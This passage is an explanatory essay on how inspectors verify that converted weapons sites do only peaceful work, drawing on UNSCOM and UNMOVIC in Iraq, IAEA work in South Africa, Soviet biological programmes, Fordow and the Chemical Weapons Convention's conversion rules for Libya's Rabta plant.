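# Verifying that a former weapons laboratory now does only peaceful work

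## The claim and why it is hard to check

Governments sometimes say that a site they built for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons now does only civilian or defensive work. Turning a site to a new use without demolishing all of it is called conversion. A converted plant is harder to check than a demolished one because visitors find running machinery, often with the same staff, and must work out what the machinery is for. AI developers now make similar claims about models and laboratories that could serve attack or defence, but most of the experience of checking such claims comes from weapons sites.

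In February 1995 a team from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, visited an Iraqi fermentation plant called Al Hakam. Iraqi officials said that the plant made pesticide and a protein supplement for chicken feed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, which draws on interviews with inspectors, reports that they found it odd that the plant had guard towers, a high barbed-wire fence, widely spaced buildings and only three chickens. The tanks and pipes indoors could have produced either feed or anthrax. Inspectors from different countries disagreed about which, and the team went home without an answer. In July Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents there in bulk.

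### Three claims in one

A statement that a former weapons site is now peaceful bundles together three claims:

- weapons work there has stopped;
- the present work is peaceful or defensive;
- the site could not quickly resume weapons work.

Nobody can show that weapons work has stopped without knowing what the work was. Inspectors therefore need a baseline, an account of the site's past that they have before the conversion and can compare with later statements. The evidence is mostly historical: purchase records, production logs, the remains of destroyed munitions, samples from old dump sites, and the recollections of staff.

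Inspectors judge whether the present work is peaceful by how well the site fits its stated business. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a retrospective by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, concluded that inspection teams need other specialists as well as weapons experts to judge this. At Al Hakam, they needed someone who knew how single-cell protein, a feed supplement, is made and could say whether the plant's design, equipment, staffing and budget made sense for making it.

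The claim that a site could not quickly resume weapons work is about ability, so even an honest owner can fail to meet it. Inspectors look at the equipment, material, knowledge and staff that remain (residual capability) and estimate how long the owner would need to resume weapons work (reconstitution time). That time can be short even at a site with an innocent history. A foreign company built the plant at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. According to UNMOVIC, the Iraqi weapons programme took it over in 1990, suspended the vaccine line, put up several brick walls and made botulinum toxin. Arguments about Fordow, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant, have often depended on the same kind of estimate.

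One of these claims can be true while another is false. UN inspectors found no evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons activity after 1991, so as far as anyone knows, the weapons work at Al Hakam had stopped. But an Iraqi insider later told the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the plant's feed and pesticide work was a "100% cover story". He added that Iraq had kept the plant "as potential for the BW program in the future" (reproduced in Daily Alert, 2004). An inspector who asked in 1994 only whether Al Hakam was making weapons agent would probably have got an accurate answer that was misleading about the plant's purpose.

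### A ban on purposes

Most of what a weapons laboratory uses is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb. The two main treaties therefore ban materials according to their purpose, type and quantity, rather than relying on a list of forbidden substances. Arms control lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

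Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, applies a similar test in its definition of chemical weapons. Article II includes "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

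The advantage of this definition is that a state cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the CWC, the definition is broad so that it covers unknown and future chemicals as well as familiar ones. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called Schedules, serve to direct inspections. A chemical on none of these lists is still a chemical weapon if its owner intends it for a prohibited use.

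The same flask may be legal in one building and illegal in another, depending on what its owner plans to do with it. An inspector can check type and quantity more easily than intent, but amounts are seldom as telling as a ton of anthrax spores, which no vaccine maker needs. *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, Smithson's notes to a book on the Iraqi inspections, quotes the arms control scholar Marie Chevrier, who argued in 1995 that for nearly any agent there is a range of quantities that would fit both peaceful and hostile purposes. Within that range, Chevrier wrote, a judgement about the owner's intent is inescapable. The BWC also permits work for "protective" purposes, which makes the judgement harder still, because people who work on defences against a disease need samples of it.

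### What each field gives an inspector

How far an inspector can get without guessing at intent depends on the kind of weapon.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material to account for | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and assay | Toxic chemicals and precursors, some of them on agreed lists; a military stock runs to several tons | Living agents and toxins; a military stock runs to kilograms, and living agents can regrow from one vial |
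| Equipment | Enrichment plants and reactors, which can serve power or weapons | Mostly dual-use, with some items that serve only weapons | All dual-use, and common in ordinary laboratories |
| Routine inspection | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None |

Verification is easiest for nuclear inspectors. They can draw up a material balance, which compares what came into a plant with what its operators used, shipped out or still hold, and someone must then explain any shortfall.

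Chemical weapons are easier to find than biological ones because they involve larger quantities. Jonathan Tucker, who inspected Al Hakam for the UN, told The Christian Science Monitor that the difference is one of tons against kilograms. According to UNMOVIC, chemical and missile programmes also use some precursors, components and machines that have no peaceful use, but it found no such item anywhere in the biological production chain. Unlike chemical weapons and missiles, it adds, biological agents replicate, so one vial of seed stock (the starter culture) is enough to produce a large amount, and confidence depends on tracing the vials. UNMOVIC considered a full account virtually impossible once Iraqi scientists had opened their vials and could have passed cultures around the country.

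Biology also lacks an inspectorate for political reasons. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, recount how a group of government experts assessed 21 possible verification measures, after which negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to write a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their working draft ended with more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around contested wording. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected a compromise text in mid-2001, saying the arrangement would be ineffective. The United States also wanted to protect information about its biodefence work, and its drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of trade secrets. In 2022 the convention's only standing staff was a three-person support unit.

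### Who judges

The IAEA usually judges claims about nuclear sites. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's inspection and accounting of nuclear material, and the agency's Board of Governors handles routine oversight. The OPCW's Executive Council does the same for the CWC. The BWC has no comparable body. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where permanent members hold a veto. Sweden proposed a fact-finding stage free of that veto as early as 1971 (Lentzos, 2015, *3D BIO*).

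The Security Council has twice created a commission for a single country, both times for Iraq. UNSCOM, and then UNMOVIC, worked there under ceasefire terms that a defeated government had to accept, while the IAEA was in charge of the nuclear side. UNSCOM could choose to inspect sites that Iraq had never declared. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, a summary of a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, describes the monitoring in Iraq as the only case of international monitoring in the biological field. Almost all practical knowledge of long-term international monitoring at biological sites therefore comes from one country under exceptional pressure.

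States also judge for themselves. British and American teams visited Soviet biological institutes from January 1991 under a three-way arrangement with Moscow, and governments everywhere check rivals' claims against their own intelligence. Intelligence can prompt an inquiry, but the Iraqi case suggests that a verdict should not rest on it. Governments gave UN inspectors a series of tips about biological weapons sites, and UNMOVIC reports that none of the facilities inspected on that basis belonged to the programme. The tips did not include Al Hakam or two other production sites. Tucker complained that governments often withhold what they know for fear of exposing their sources.

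### Why a negative is harder to show

An inspector can show that weapons work took place with one filled bomb or one production log, but showing that none is taking place would require checking every room, every night shift and every off-site store, which no visit does. In September 1991 inspectors took samples from equipment at Al Hakam, and an outside laboratory found no warfare agents in them. In 1996, after Iraq had confessed and disclosed where it dumped its stocks, samples from the dump sites contained raised levels of anthrax spores.

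The value of a clean result depends on how likely the visit was to detect weapons work if there was any. Let *p* be the probability of weapons work before the visit and *d* the chance that the visit would detect it. If an innocent site never triggers a false alarm, a clean result changes the probability of weapons work to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose an inspector starts at 50%. If the visit had a 90% chance of detecting weapons work, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9%. If the host has scrubbed the pipes and the chance of detection is only 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 44%. UNMOVIC likewise notes that an active deception campaign minimises the chance of finding hard evidence, and that inspectors should not rely on samples alone when they can also use interviews, financial and procurement records, and the links between people and organisations.

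The formula overstates how much a positive result proves, because real tests raise false alarms. Even a correct positive is weaker evidence when the material also has peaceful uses. For example, a laboratory that develops anthrax vaccine would normally have anthrax.

Practitioners set the standard for verification below proof. Smithson cites Kraatz-Wadsack's definition, which requires timely, "clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance" that is good enough for someone to reach a judgement. Governments have disagreed for decades about whether verification can meet even that standard in biology. Ronald Lehman, speaking for the United States in 1991, called the Biological Weapons Convention "not effectively verifiable", and another American official said so in stronger terms in 2002. Lentzos explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that a state can make significant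 quantities of agent in small, easily hidden facilities, using fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers that laboratories everywhere own. Those on the other side accept that biological verification cannot be as accurate as nuclear verification, but they argue that declarations, visits and investigations can still build a satisfactory level of confidence.

UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq could not completely hide its programme under a comprehensive and intrusive inspection regime, which counts against the view that inspection is futile. But it took inspectors four years to get Iraq to admit to the programme. It also took powers that former inspectors interviewed by Smithson thought very unlikely in an ordinary treaty: frequent inspections on suspicion, with no right of refusal and the threat of military force. Inspectors with years and free access will probably uncover a large deception, but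 a two-day visit under agreed limits is a much weaker test.

### The order of the task

Inspectors need to establish a baseline first, because without one they cannot tell whether the work has changed or continued. They also need to do it quickly. Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms on 6 April 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, but the first biological team did not start work there until August. By then Iraq had cleaned its production sites, removed records, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories.

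The conditions of conversion come next. They cover what the owner must destroy, may keep and must declare. Inspectors then negotiate access and use it, knowing that the host has had time to prepare. They compare the equipment, materials and output with the stated purpose. If that purpose is defence against weapons, they must also separate defensive research from weapons research, which can look much the same in the laboratory. They measure the remaining capability too, because even a truthful account of the present work doesn't show what the laboratory could still do. Finally, someone must reach a separate verdict on each of the three claims from incomplete evidence.

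## Establishing what the laboratory did before

Inspectors looking at an empty workshop need to know that it once cast uranium for bombs before they can ask where the furnaces went, who ran them and what became of the uranium.

South Africa is the best example of the difference, because IAEA inspectors visited some of the same sites before and after learning what had happened there. In 1992, acting on information they had, they asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there.

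As far as anyone knows, this was correct. But in the 1970s South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground nuclear tests, and the inspectors had very likely been standing in a corrugated iron shed built over one of them in 1987. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's bombs, recalled the shed's construction.

### What South Africa declared

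South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that September. By then it had secretly dismantled six nuclear bombs and the finished parts of a seventh. In October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, which included a large stock of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). Robert Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that outside observers correctly concluded that the stock came from a weapons programme. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff and later inspected the programme.

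Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the list did not mention weapons. Stumpf argued that South Africa had no duty to mention them. He said the treaty applies only from the date a state joins, and that the IAEA's instructions covered material and facilities but not projects that had already ended.

A declaration commits the state to an account that inspectors can test, but it proves little on its own and can mislead by omission even when every entry is accurate. In 1992 South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the enrichment plants, told the IAEA that it had once chosen a site near Mosselbay for a research reactor and then dropped the project. The inspectors did not visit the site because nobody had built anything there. A year later they learned that the plans had included making plutonium and tritium, which the weapons programme might have used. Officials also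 described Building 5000, at the Pelindaba nuclear centre, as an abandoned facility for reactor experiments, but Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, thinks early weapons manufacture probably took place there.

### Rebuilding the enrichment history

The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list was complete. Counting the declared highly enriched uranium (HEU) would not reveal an undeclared stock, so its team tried to work out how much HEU South Africa could have made. All of the country's HEU came from one pilot plant, which began producing it in January 1978 and shut down for good in February 1990.

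South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The team thought these were not enough, and South Africa then agreed to add accounting records, figures for imported uranium, the AEC's calculations of past losses, and data on electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors checked the records at random for consistency and looked closely at periods when production rose or fell. They also analysed samples of the enriched and depleted uranium.

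Old operating records are strong evidence because staff wrote them to run the plant, mostly before anyone expected an inspection. A forger would have to make fifteen years of equipment logs and transfer registers agree with one another and with about ten years of electricity readings. The IAEA team found that these records did agree and that they matched the declared production. But the AEC's managers had measured carefully only what they thought valuable, so the records were less reliable for everything else.

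This mattered because an enrichment plant has two outputs. It takes in natural uranium, concentrates the uranium-235 into a small enriched product, and leaves a much larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. The tails still contain some uranium-235, and inspectors have to count it. The standard calculation is the material balance:

MUF = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*

*B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out and *E* is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". For an enrichment plant, inspectors calculate the balance for uranium-235 by multiplying each quantity of uranium by the fraction that is uranium-235.

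Suppose that a plant starts and ends a period empty and has these records:

| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 content | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711 |
| HEU out | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Tails out | 99,750 | 0.456% | 455 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | | 31 |

The 31 kg of uranium-235 unaccounted for might be in a secret store, or the tails might have averaged 0.487% instead of 0.456%, in which case nothing is missing. The total weight of uranium doesn't help distinguish the two, because a small amount of hidden highly enriched uranium would barely change it.

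South Africa had this problem on a larger scale. According to Stumpf, the tails cylinders held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did, and nobody had mixed their contents evenly or analysed them accurately. The IAEA calculated an apparent discrepancy, which it suggested might come from poor measurement of the tails. Neither the agency nor South Africa published the size of the discrepancy, but Cochran estimated it from figures that the AEC had released. The AEC gave the average uranium-235 content of the tails as 0.456%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 0.071 percentage points. For roughly 371,000 kg of tails, that error comes to about 263 kg of uranium-235. The AEC also said that twice the standard deviation was over five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran took this to mean that 88 to 105 kg was missing.

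By Cochran's figures, that amount would be enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb and nearly enough for a second. Yet it is well under half of one standard deviation, and a true average of about 0.483% in the tails would explain it. The balance alone therefore could not establish South Africa's guilt or innocence. In a January 1993 report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*, the US government said there were "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with the treaty.

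The inspectors went back over the plant's history in more detail to narrow the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes four more visits, on which the team questioned AEC officials, went through many thousands of records, and re-examined those of particular production runs and shutdowns. The AEC also supplied technical reports on chemical losses that were peculiar to the plant's process and had affected its output. These clarifications reduced the discrepancy substantially, and the agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's outputs were consistent with the uranium fed into it.

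The team also estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced, given its capacity and operating history. The declared amount was consistent with that estimate. This is evidence against a large secret stock, because the plant had no time or capacity to produce the extra material. The check was not fully independent, though, since it relied on many of the same operating records.

The work took 21 months, by Stumpf's count. A similar discrepancy at a second, larger plant was still unresolved when the IAEA reported in September 1993. The agency had given it lower priority because the plant was designed for low-enriched fuel. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, later published their own account of the verification, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995). Kelley, who cites it, says the agency had officially finished verifying the original list by 1995.

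### What the disclosure added

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Two IAEA inspectors were already in the country for the uranium work, and the next day they visited some of the main weapons facilities. De Klerk gave the IAEA access to the programme's sites and records. Stumpf describes South Africa's offer to the inspectors as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

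According to Kelley, the government granted every request for access. The two sides had agreed on two exceptions in advance. Inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers who had helped the programme, because people and companies still in South Africa might face prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley says that neither restriction prevented them from reaching a conclusion. But the first left a gap in the history, which inspectors would want to fill if they worried that a network of suppliers might start up again.

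Access let the inspectors trace the HEU into the weapons programme and back out. The AEC had sent it to Armscor, the state arms company, which made most of the bombs at a site called the Circle. The inspectors compared both organisations' transfer records and concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU before safeguards began. They also checked the log books kept during each weapon's construction against handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and matched the identification numbers on the surviving components. These checks allowed them to link the declared uranium to a specific number of bombs, which they could not have done from the plant records.

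The inspectors could also check places that South Africa had not listed. One site they visited was the Alkantpan firing range, where engineers had tested armour-piercing rounds made of depleted uranium. Some of the techniques overlap with nuclear weapons work, but they found no apparent link to the programme. Without access, they might have treated the range as suspect for years.

The record still had large gaps. De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the weapons documents on 17 March, and officials finished destroying them the day before his speech. No records showed how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices. Staff explained that the programme had treated it as ordinary metal. No one had documented the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test.

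The IAEA team wrote its history of the programme from surviving documents and interviews with senior staff. Inspectors can learn from interviews why a plant stopped for six months or what an unlabelled room was for, and they can compare the answers of people who worked apart. But memories fade, and former colleagues may share an interest in one version of events. Accounts of the South African project differ on when it turned from peaceful explosives to weapons. The IAEA's history gives 1974, while Stumpf says that the official aim remained peaceful until about 1977. A 1983 US intelligence report, cited in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, dates the launch of a weapons programme to 1973. Inspectors cannot settle the date from the uranium balance, because the plant would have made the same material for either purpose.

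Physical traces can mislead as well. Kelley reports that inspectors unexpectedly found HEU at a firing site. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium, where one had contaminated the other.

Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. But inspectors have a reason to destroy bomb drawings, which are evidence of past work and also instructions for repeating it. In 1993 the IAEA team recommended destroying the drawings and photographs that revealed sensitive dimensions, and keeping the archive records for only three more months. Kelley says that in the late 1990s the agency lost the records of its day-to-day work in South Africa, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them.

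The IAEA first formally concluded in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A future inspector may still need the baseline because the country keeps a stock of highly enriched uranium, largely left over from the weapons programme, according to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

### Biology: a form and two defectors

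Biological inspectors have no equivalent of the uranium balance and, unlike the CWC, the BWC does not oblige members to declare past weapons work to an inspectorate. Instead, members agreed in 1991 to submit a set of information forms each year. One of these, Form F, is for declaring any offensive or defensive biological research programme since 1 January 1946. It has to include when the programme ran and a summary of the work, including any production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling and destruction, but nobody checks the answers.

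David Kelly, a British inspector who visited Soviet biological institutes, called the form "too minimalist" in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. He argued that the account of research and development it asks for gives outsiders no sound basis for judging how large a programme was, what it achieved or whether disarmament is complete. He wanted a full and unambiguous account, preferably in writing. States could give it in confidence, so it could include technical details that would be dangerous to publish.

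Russia's 1992 entry shows that a state can use the form to admit to a past programme without describing it fully. The entry acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 to March 1992, which the Soviet Union had denied having. But the United States and Britain could not reconstruct the programme from the entry, and in September 1992 Russia promised them it would clarify it. In April 1994 the two Western governments gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave a presentation on its programme that October, but according to David Kelly it fell well short of what the two governments expected.

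Western inspectors used intelligence as their baseline, and much of it came from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989, and his account led the British and American governments to confront the Soviet government. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran the institute, defected in 1992. A defector can explain things that an outsider can't see in a photograph, such as what a room was for, which official story is false and who knew the truth.

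A defector's knowledge also ends on the day he leaves, and in a secret programme it may never have extended beyond a few buildings. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes how compartmentalisation hid the full scale of Soviet work even from senior members of the Politburo. Alibek saw more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, but the military side of the programme remained largely hidden from the West. A defector may also repeat claims about events he did not witness. Alibek said that the Red Army had used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops at Stalingrad in 1942, before he was born, and outside experts have disputed this. Inspectors can gain confidence in a defector's account by checking part of it. Kelly reports that visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the institutes they covered, which made his description of other sites more credible.

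People outside a programme can also supply part of the baseline. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and studied data on the outbreak. According to NTI, they concluded that the spores had come from a military facility.

### Satellite images and the Iranian archive

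Satellite images are good at showing when construction began, how large a site is and whether it has unusual security. They reveal a site's purpose only when the visible works are distinctive. The purpose of the Kalahari test site was fairly clear. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States about activity there, and South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. According to Stumpf, the evidence of this activity supposedly came from satellites.

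Fordow was harder to interpret. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007 for an enrichment plant, but the agency had images of construction there between 2002 and 2004. Iran replied that it had first set the area aside for shelters against attack. The images showed digging, but not whether the tunnels were for shelters or for a plant to make bomb material.

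In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on Iran's past nuclear work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the seizure that April and said it included about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Much of the material concerned the Amad Plan, a weapons project that Iran halted in 2003. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studied some of the documents, concluded that Fordow began as part of that project and was meant to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. If they are right, Iran had repurposed a weapons site as the civilian plant it declared in 2009.

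Iranian officials called the archive a fabrication. Even if the documents are genuine, Israel took them in secret and chose which ones outsiders could see, so nobody else can check the full chain of custody or know what the selection leaves out. A plan is also weaker evidence than a production log, because organisations often plan things they never do. Iran started enriching at Fordow years after it halted the Amad Plan, so the papers are much better evidence of why it dug the tunnels than of what it later meant to do there.

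Such documents are best used to decide where inspectors should look. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that outside analysts had linked to the archive. Iran refused for months, arguing that it did not have to answer allegations about its past, and let inspectors in that August and September. Samples from both sites contained particles of processed uranium. This gave the agency its own evidence that nuclear material had been there, which Iran had to explain regardless of any doubts about the documents. The samples did not authenticate the whole archive or establish what Fordow was for.

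## Setting the conditions for conversion

The CWC is the only treaty that sets out in full how a state may convert a weapons plant to peaceful use. The rules are in Section D of Part V of its Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The BWC and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no equivalent, so anyone setting conditions for a biological or nuclear site must write their own or borrow from the chemical rules.

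A chemical weapons plant is normally demolished. The owner must stop work at once and close the plant within 90 days. Closing it includes disconnecting the process controls, blocking pipes with metal plates called blind flanges, and cutting the road and rail routes that heavy vehicles would use. The owner must then destroy everything, including ordinary pumps and sheds. According to FAS's *Article V*, a copy of the treaty article on these plants, a state may ask to convert a plant only "in exceptional cases of compelling need".

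Conversion has been fairly common, although the treaty reserves it for exceptional cases. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that 14 states have declared 97 production facilities since the treaty came into force. States destroyed 74 of them, and five states converted the other 23, nearly a quarter of the total. These are counts of facilities rather than sites, and the Libyan site at Rabta accounts for two facilities.

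### Asking for permission

The state first sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General. If the plant was already doing peaceful work when the treaty took effect for that state, the request is due within 30 days of that date. Otherwise it is due within 30 days of the decision to convert, and no later than four years after the treaty took effect for the state.

The request must justify the conversion in detail, including the economic need if the plant is not yet in civilian use. The state must name every chemical the plant will make, process or consume, with annual quantities and a flow diagram. It must also list the buildings and equipment it wants to keep and those it will destroy, and say what every other facility at the site does. Inspectors can use these details later, for example by comparing the owner's stated consumption of 40 tons of a solvent per year with purchase records five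 years on.

The state must also explain how it will prevent standby capability, which is weapons capacity kept ready inside a site used for something else. This puts the burden of explanation on the state, whereas at Al Hakam it fell on the UN inspectors.

A plant already in civilian use may keep running while the request is pending, but only if the state certifies that it has disabled the specialised equipment and buildings and is not using them. Without that certificate, all activity has to stop. The OPCW's Executive Council can also order a shutdown and suspend the request until inspectors confirm that the owner has complied.

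Inspectors must visit within 90 days of the request. They check whether the information is accurate, study the plant's technical characteristics and consider what conditions would make peaceful use acceptable. The Director-General then sends recommendations to all member states.

The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, makes the final decision based on the Executive Council's recommendation. An objection from any member can delay the decision for up to 90 days while the interested states look for a solution. The Conference then decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, so no single member can veto a conversion.

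After a conversion is approved, the state and the OPCW must conclude a facility agreement before work can begin. The agreement is due within 90 days of the decision and contains the conditions of use and the verification measures. At least 180 days before work starts, the state must also submit detailed plans showing the layout before and after conversion and what will happen to each item on the inventory. If the state and the Council cannot agree on how to verify the work, inspectors monitor it continuously, with instruments and people on site. This is probably more intrusive than most negotiated plans, so the state has little to gain from hard bargaining.

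### What the owner must destroy and give up

The owner must destroy all specialised equipment, which distinguishes a weapons plant from an ordinary one, such as machines for filling munitions and equipment for synthesising or purifying the agent. The owner must also remove any building features that a normal factory would not have. Ordinary equipment and buildings can stay.

Article V requires that a converted plant be no more capable of returning to weapons production than any other peaceful facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. A converted plant can therefore pass even if its owner could eventually make weapons there. A stricter standard would be hard to defend, since many ordinary chemical works could make some toxic agent if their owners spent enough time and money altering them. But the standard is vague because ordinary works vary a great deal. A plant that resembles a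 pesticide factory, for example, is closer to making nerve agent than one that resembles a soap factory.

The annex deals with much of this problem by restricting what a converted plant may do. The restrictions depend on the treaty's three lists of chemicals:

- Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard agent.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that can serve weapons production but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, which is a precursor of mustard agent and also an ingredient of some inks.
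- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that can serve weapons production but that industry makes in large quantities. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics.

A converted plant may not make, process or consume any chemical on Schedule 1 or 2. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary factories, which may use Schedule 2 chemicals if they declare them. The converted plant also may not make other highly toxic chemicals, or do work that needs special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive ones, unless the Executive Council decides that this poses no risk to the treaty's purpose.

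These bans make the inspector's job much easier because, unlike the general purpose criterion, they do not depend on intent. A Schedule 2 chemical in a converted plant's process is a breach whatever the owner's reasons. Inspectors still need to interpret samples carefully, because a trace of an old agent in a drain could be left over from the plant's previous work.

The annex also sets conditions for a state that temporarily converts a production plant into one that destroys chemical weapons. Restarting production there must take at least as long as it would at a closed plant under maintenance, and the owner must eventually demolish the plant. Section D sets no such legal minimum on reconstitution time for permanent conversion and relies on the comparison with ordinary industry.

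### Ten years of inspection and then a new decision

For ten years after the Director-General certifies the conversion, the owner must give inspectors unimpeded access to the converted facility at any time. Inspectors may observe every area, activity and piece of equipment there, and may take samples from anywhere in it to test for Schedule 1 chemicals, their stable by-products and breakdown products, and Schedule 2 chemicals. Elsewhere on the plant site they have only managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. The state must report each year on what the facility does, and it normally pays for the verification.

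Under the annex, the Executive Council decides what happens after ten years, on the advice of the OPCW's staff. It did so in February 2012 for the plants that had already passed the ten-year mark. In 2013 the OPCW's Third Review Conference, a meeting of member states, noted this decision and said it kept the monitoring of these plants consistent with applying the treaty effectively and without discrimination.

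Inspectors now seem to visit converted plants rarely. They made only two inspections at converted plants in 2024, both in Libya, according to the OPCW's report on its work that year (OPCW, 2025). These took 25 of the 3,530 inspector-days the OPCW spent on all its inspections and missions. No inspector visited the other 21 plants to check them as former weapons plants.

Some of those 21 may still be inspected as ordinary chemical works, but only in the categories for Schedule 3 and for other chemical production, because they may not handle Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. The OPCW made 147 inspections in those two categories worldwide in 2024. Whether that is enough depends on whether inspectors are worried about a plant's equipment or a government's intentions. If the owner destroyed the specialised equipment and never replaced it, a plant twenty years after conversion may be no more dangerous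 than any other works of its type. But a new government could decide to make weapons in the eleventh year as easily as in the second, and ten years of good behaviour would be little evidence of what it intends.

### Rabta before the treaty

Libya's plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, shows how much the conditions matter, because Libya twice made much the same claim about it. In the late 1980s the United States accused Libya of building a chemical weapons factory there with the help of West German companies. Libya said it was a pharmaceutical plant. In March 1990 a serious fire was reported at the site, but American officials came to regard it as a hoax meant to make the plant look out of action. Libya continued to call the site civilian and formally opened a pharmaceutical factory there in 1995, but Western governments did not believe that Rabta had become harmless.

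Outsiders who suspected that Libya had made chemical weapons at Rabta were right. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2004, it declared two chemical weapons production facilities at the site, under the names Rabta Pharmaceutical Factory 1 and Rabta Pharmaceutical Factory 2. It is less clear how far the outsiders were right about the site in the 1990s. Libya appears to have stopped making mustard agent there around 1990, so the claim that weapons work had ended may have been true by the time it opened the pharmaceutical factory. But Libya had not admitted the earlier work or let international inspectors examine the site, so outsiders had no baseline to compare the factory with and could not tell whether the weapons equipment was still inside.

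In 2004 Libya again proposed to make medicines at Rabta, and this time the United States and Britain campaigned for the plan. The stated purpose had barely changed, but Libya had now admitted what the plant was and agreed to destroy its specialised equipment and let inspectors in.

### Changing the treaty for one plant

The annex required states to finish all conversions within six years of the treaty's entry into force. That period had ended in April 2003, before Libya joined, so under the existing rules Libya would have had to demolish Rabta.

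Libya proposed a change to the annex in July 2004. US diplomatic cables in *Cablegate*, a collection on the New Zealand news site Scoop, show that the proposal took a lot of lobbying. Twelve states sponsored it at submission, among them the United States, Britain, Italy and eight African countries. Tunisia's delegate argued that African countries needed to act for themselves against AIDS and other diseases, and Algeria called the matter humanitarian.

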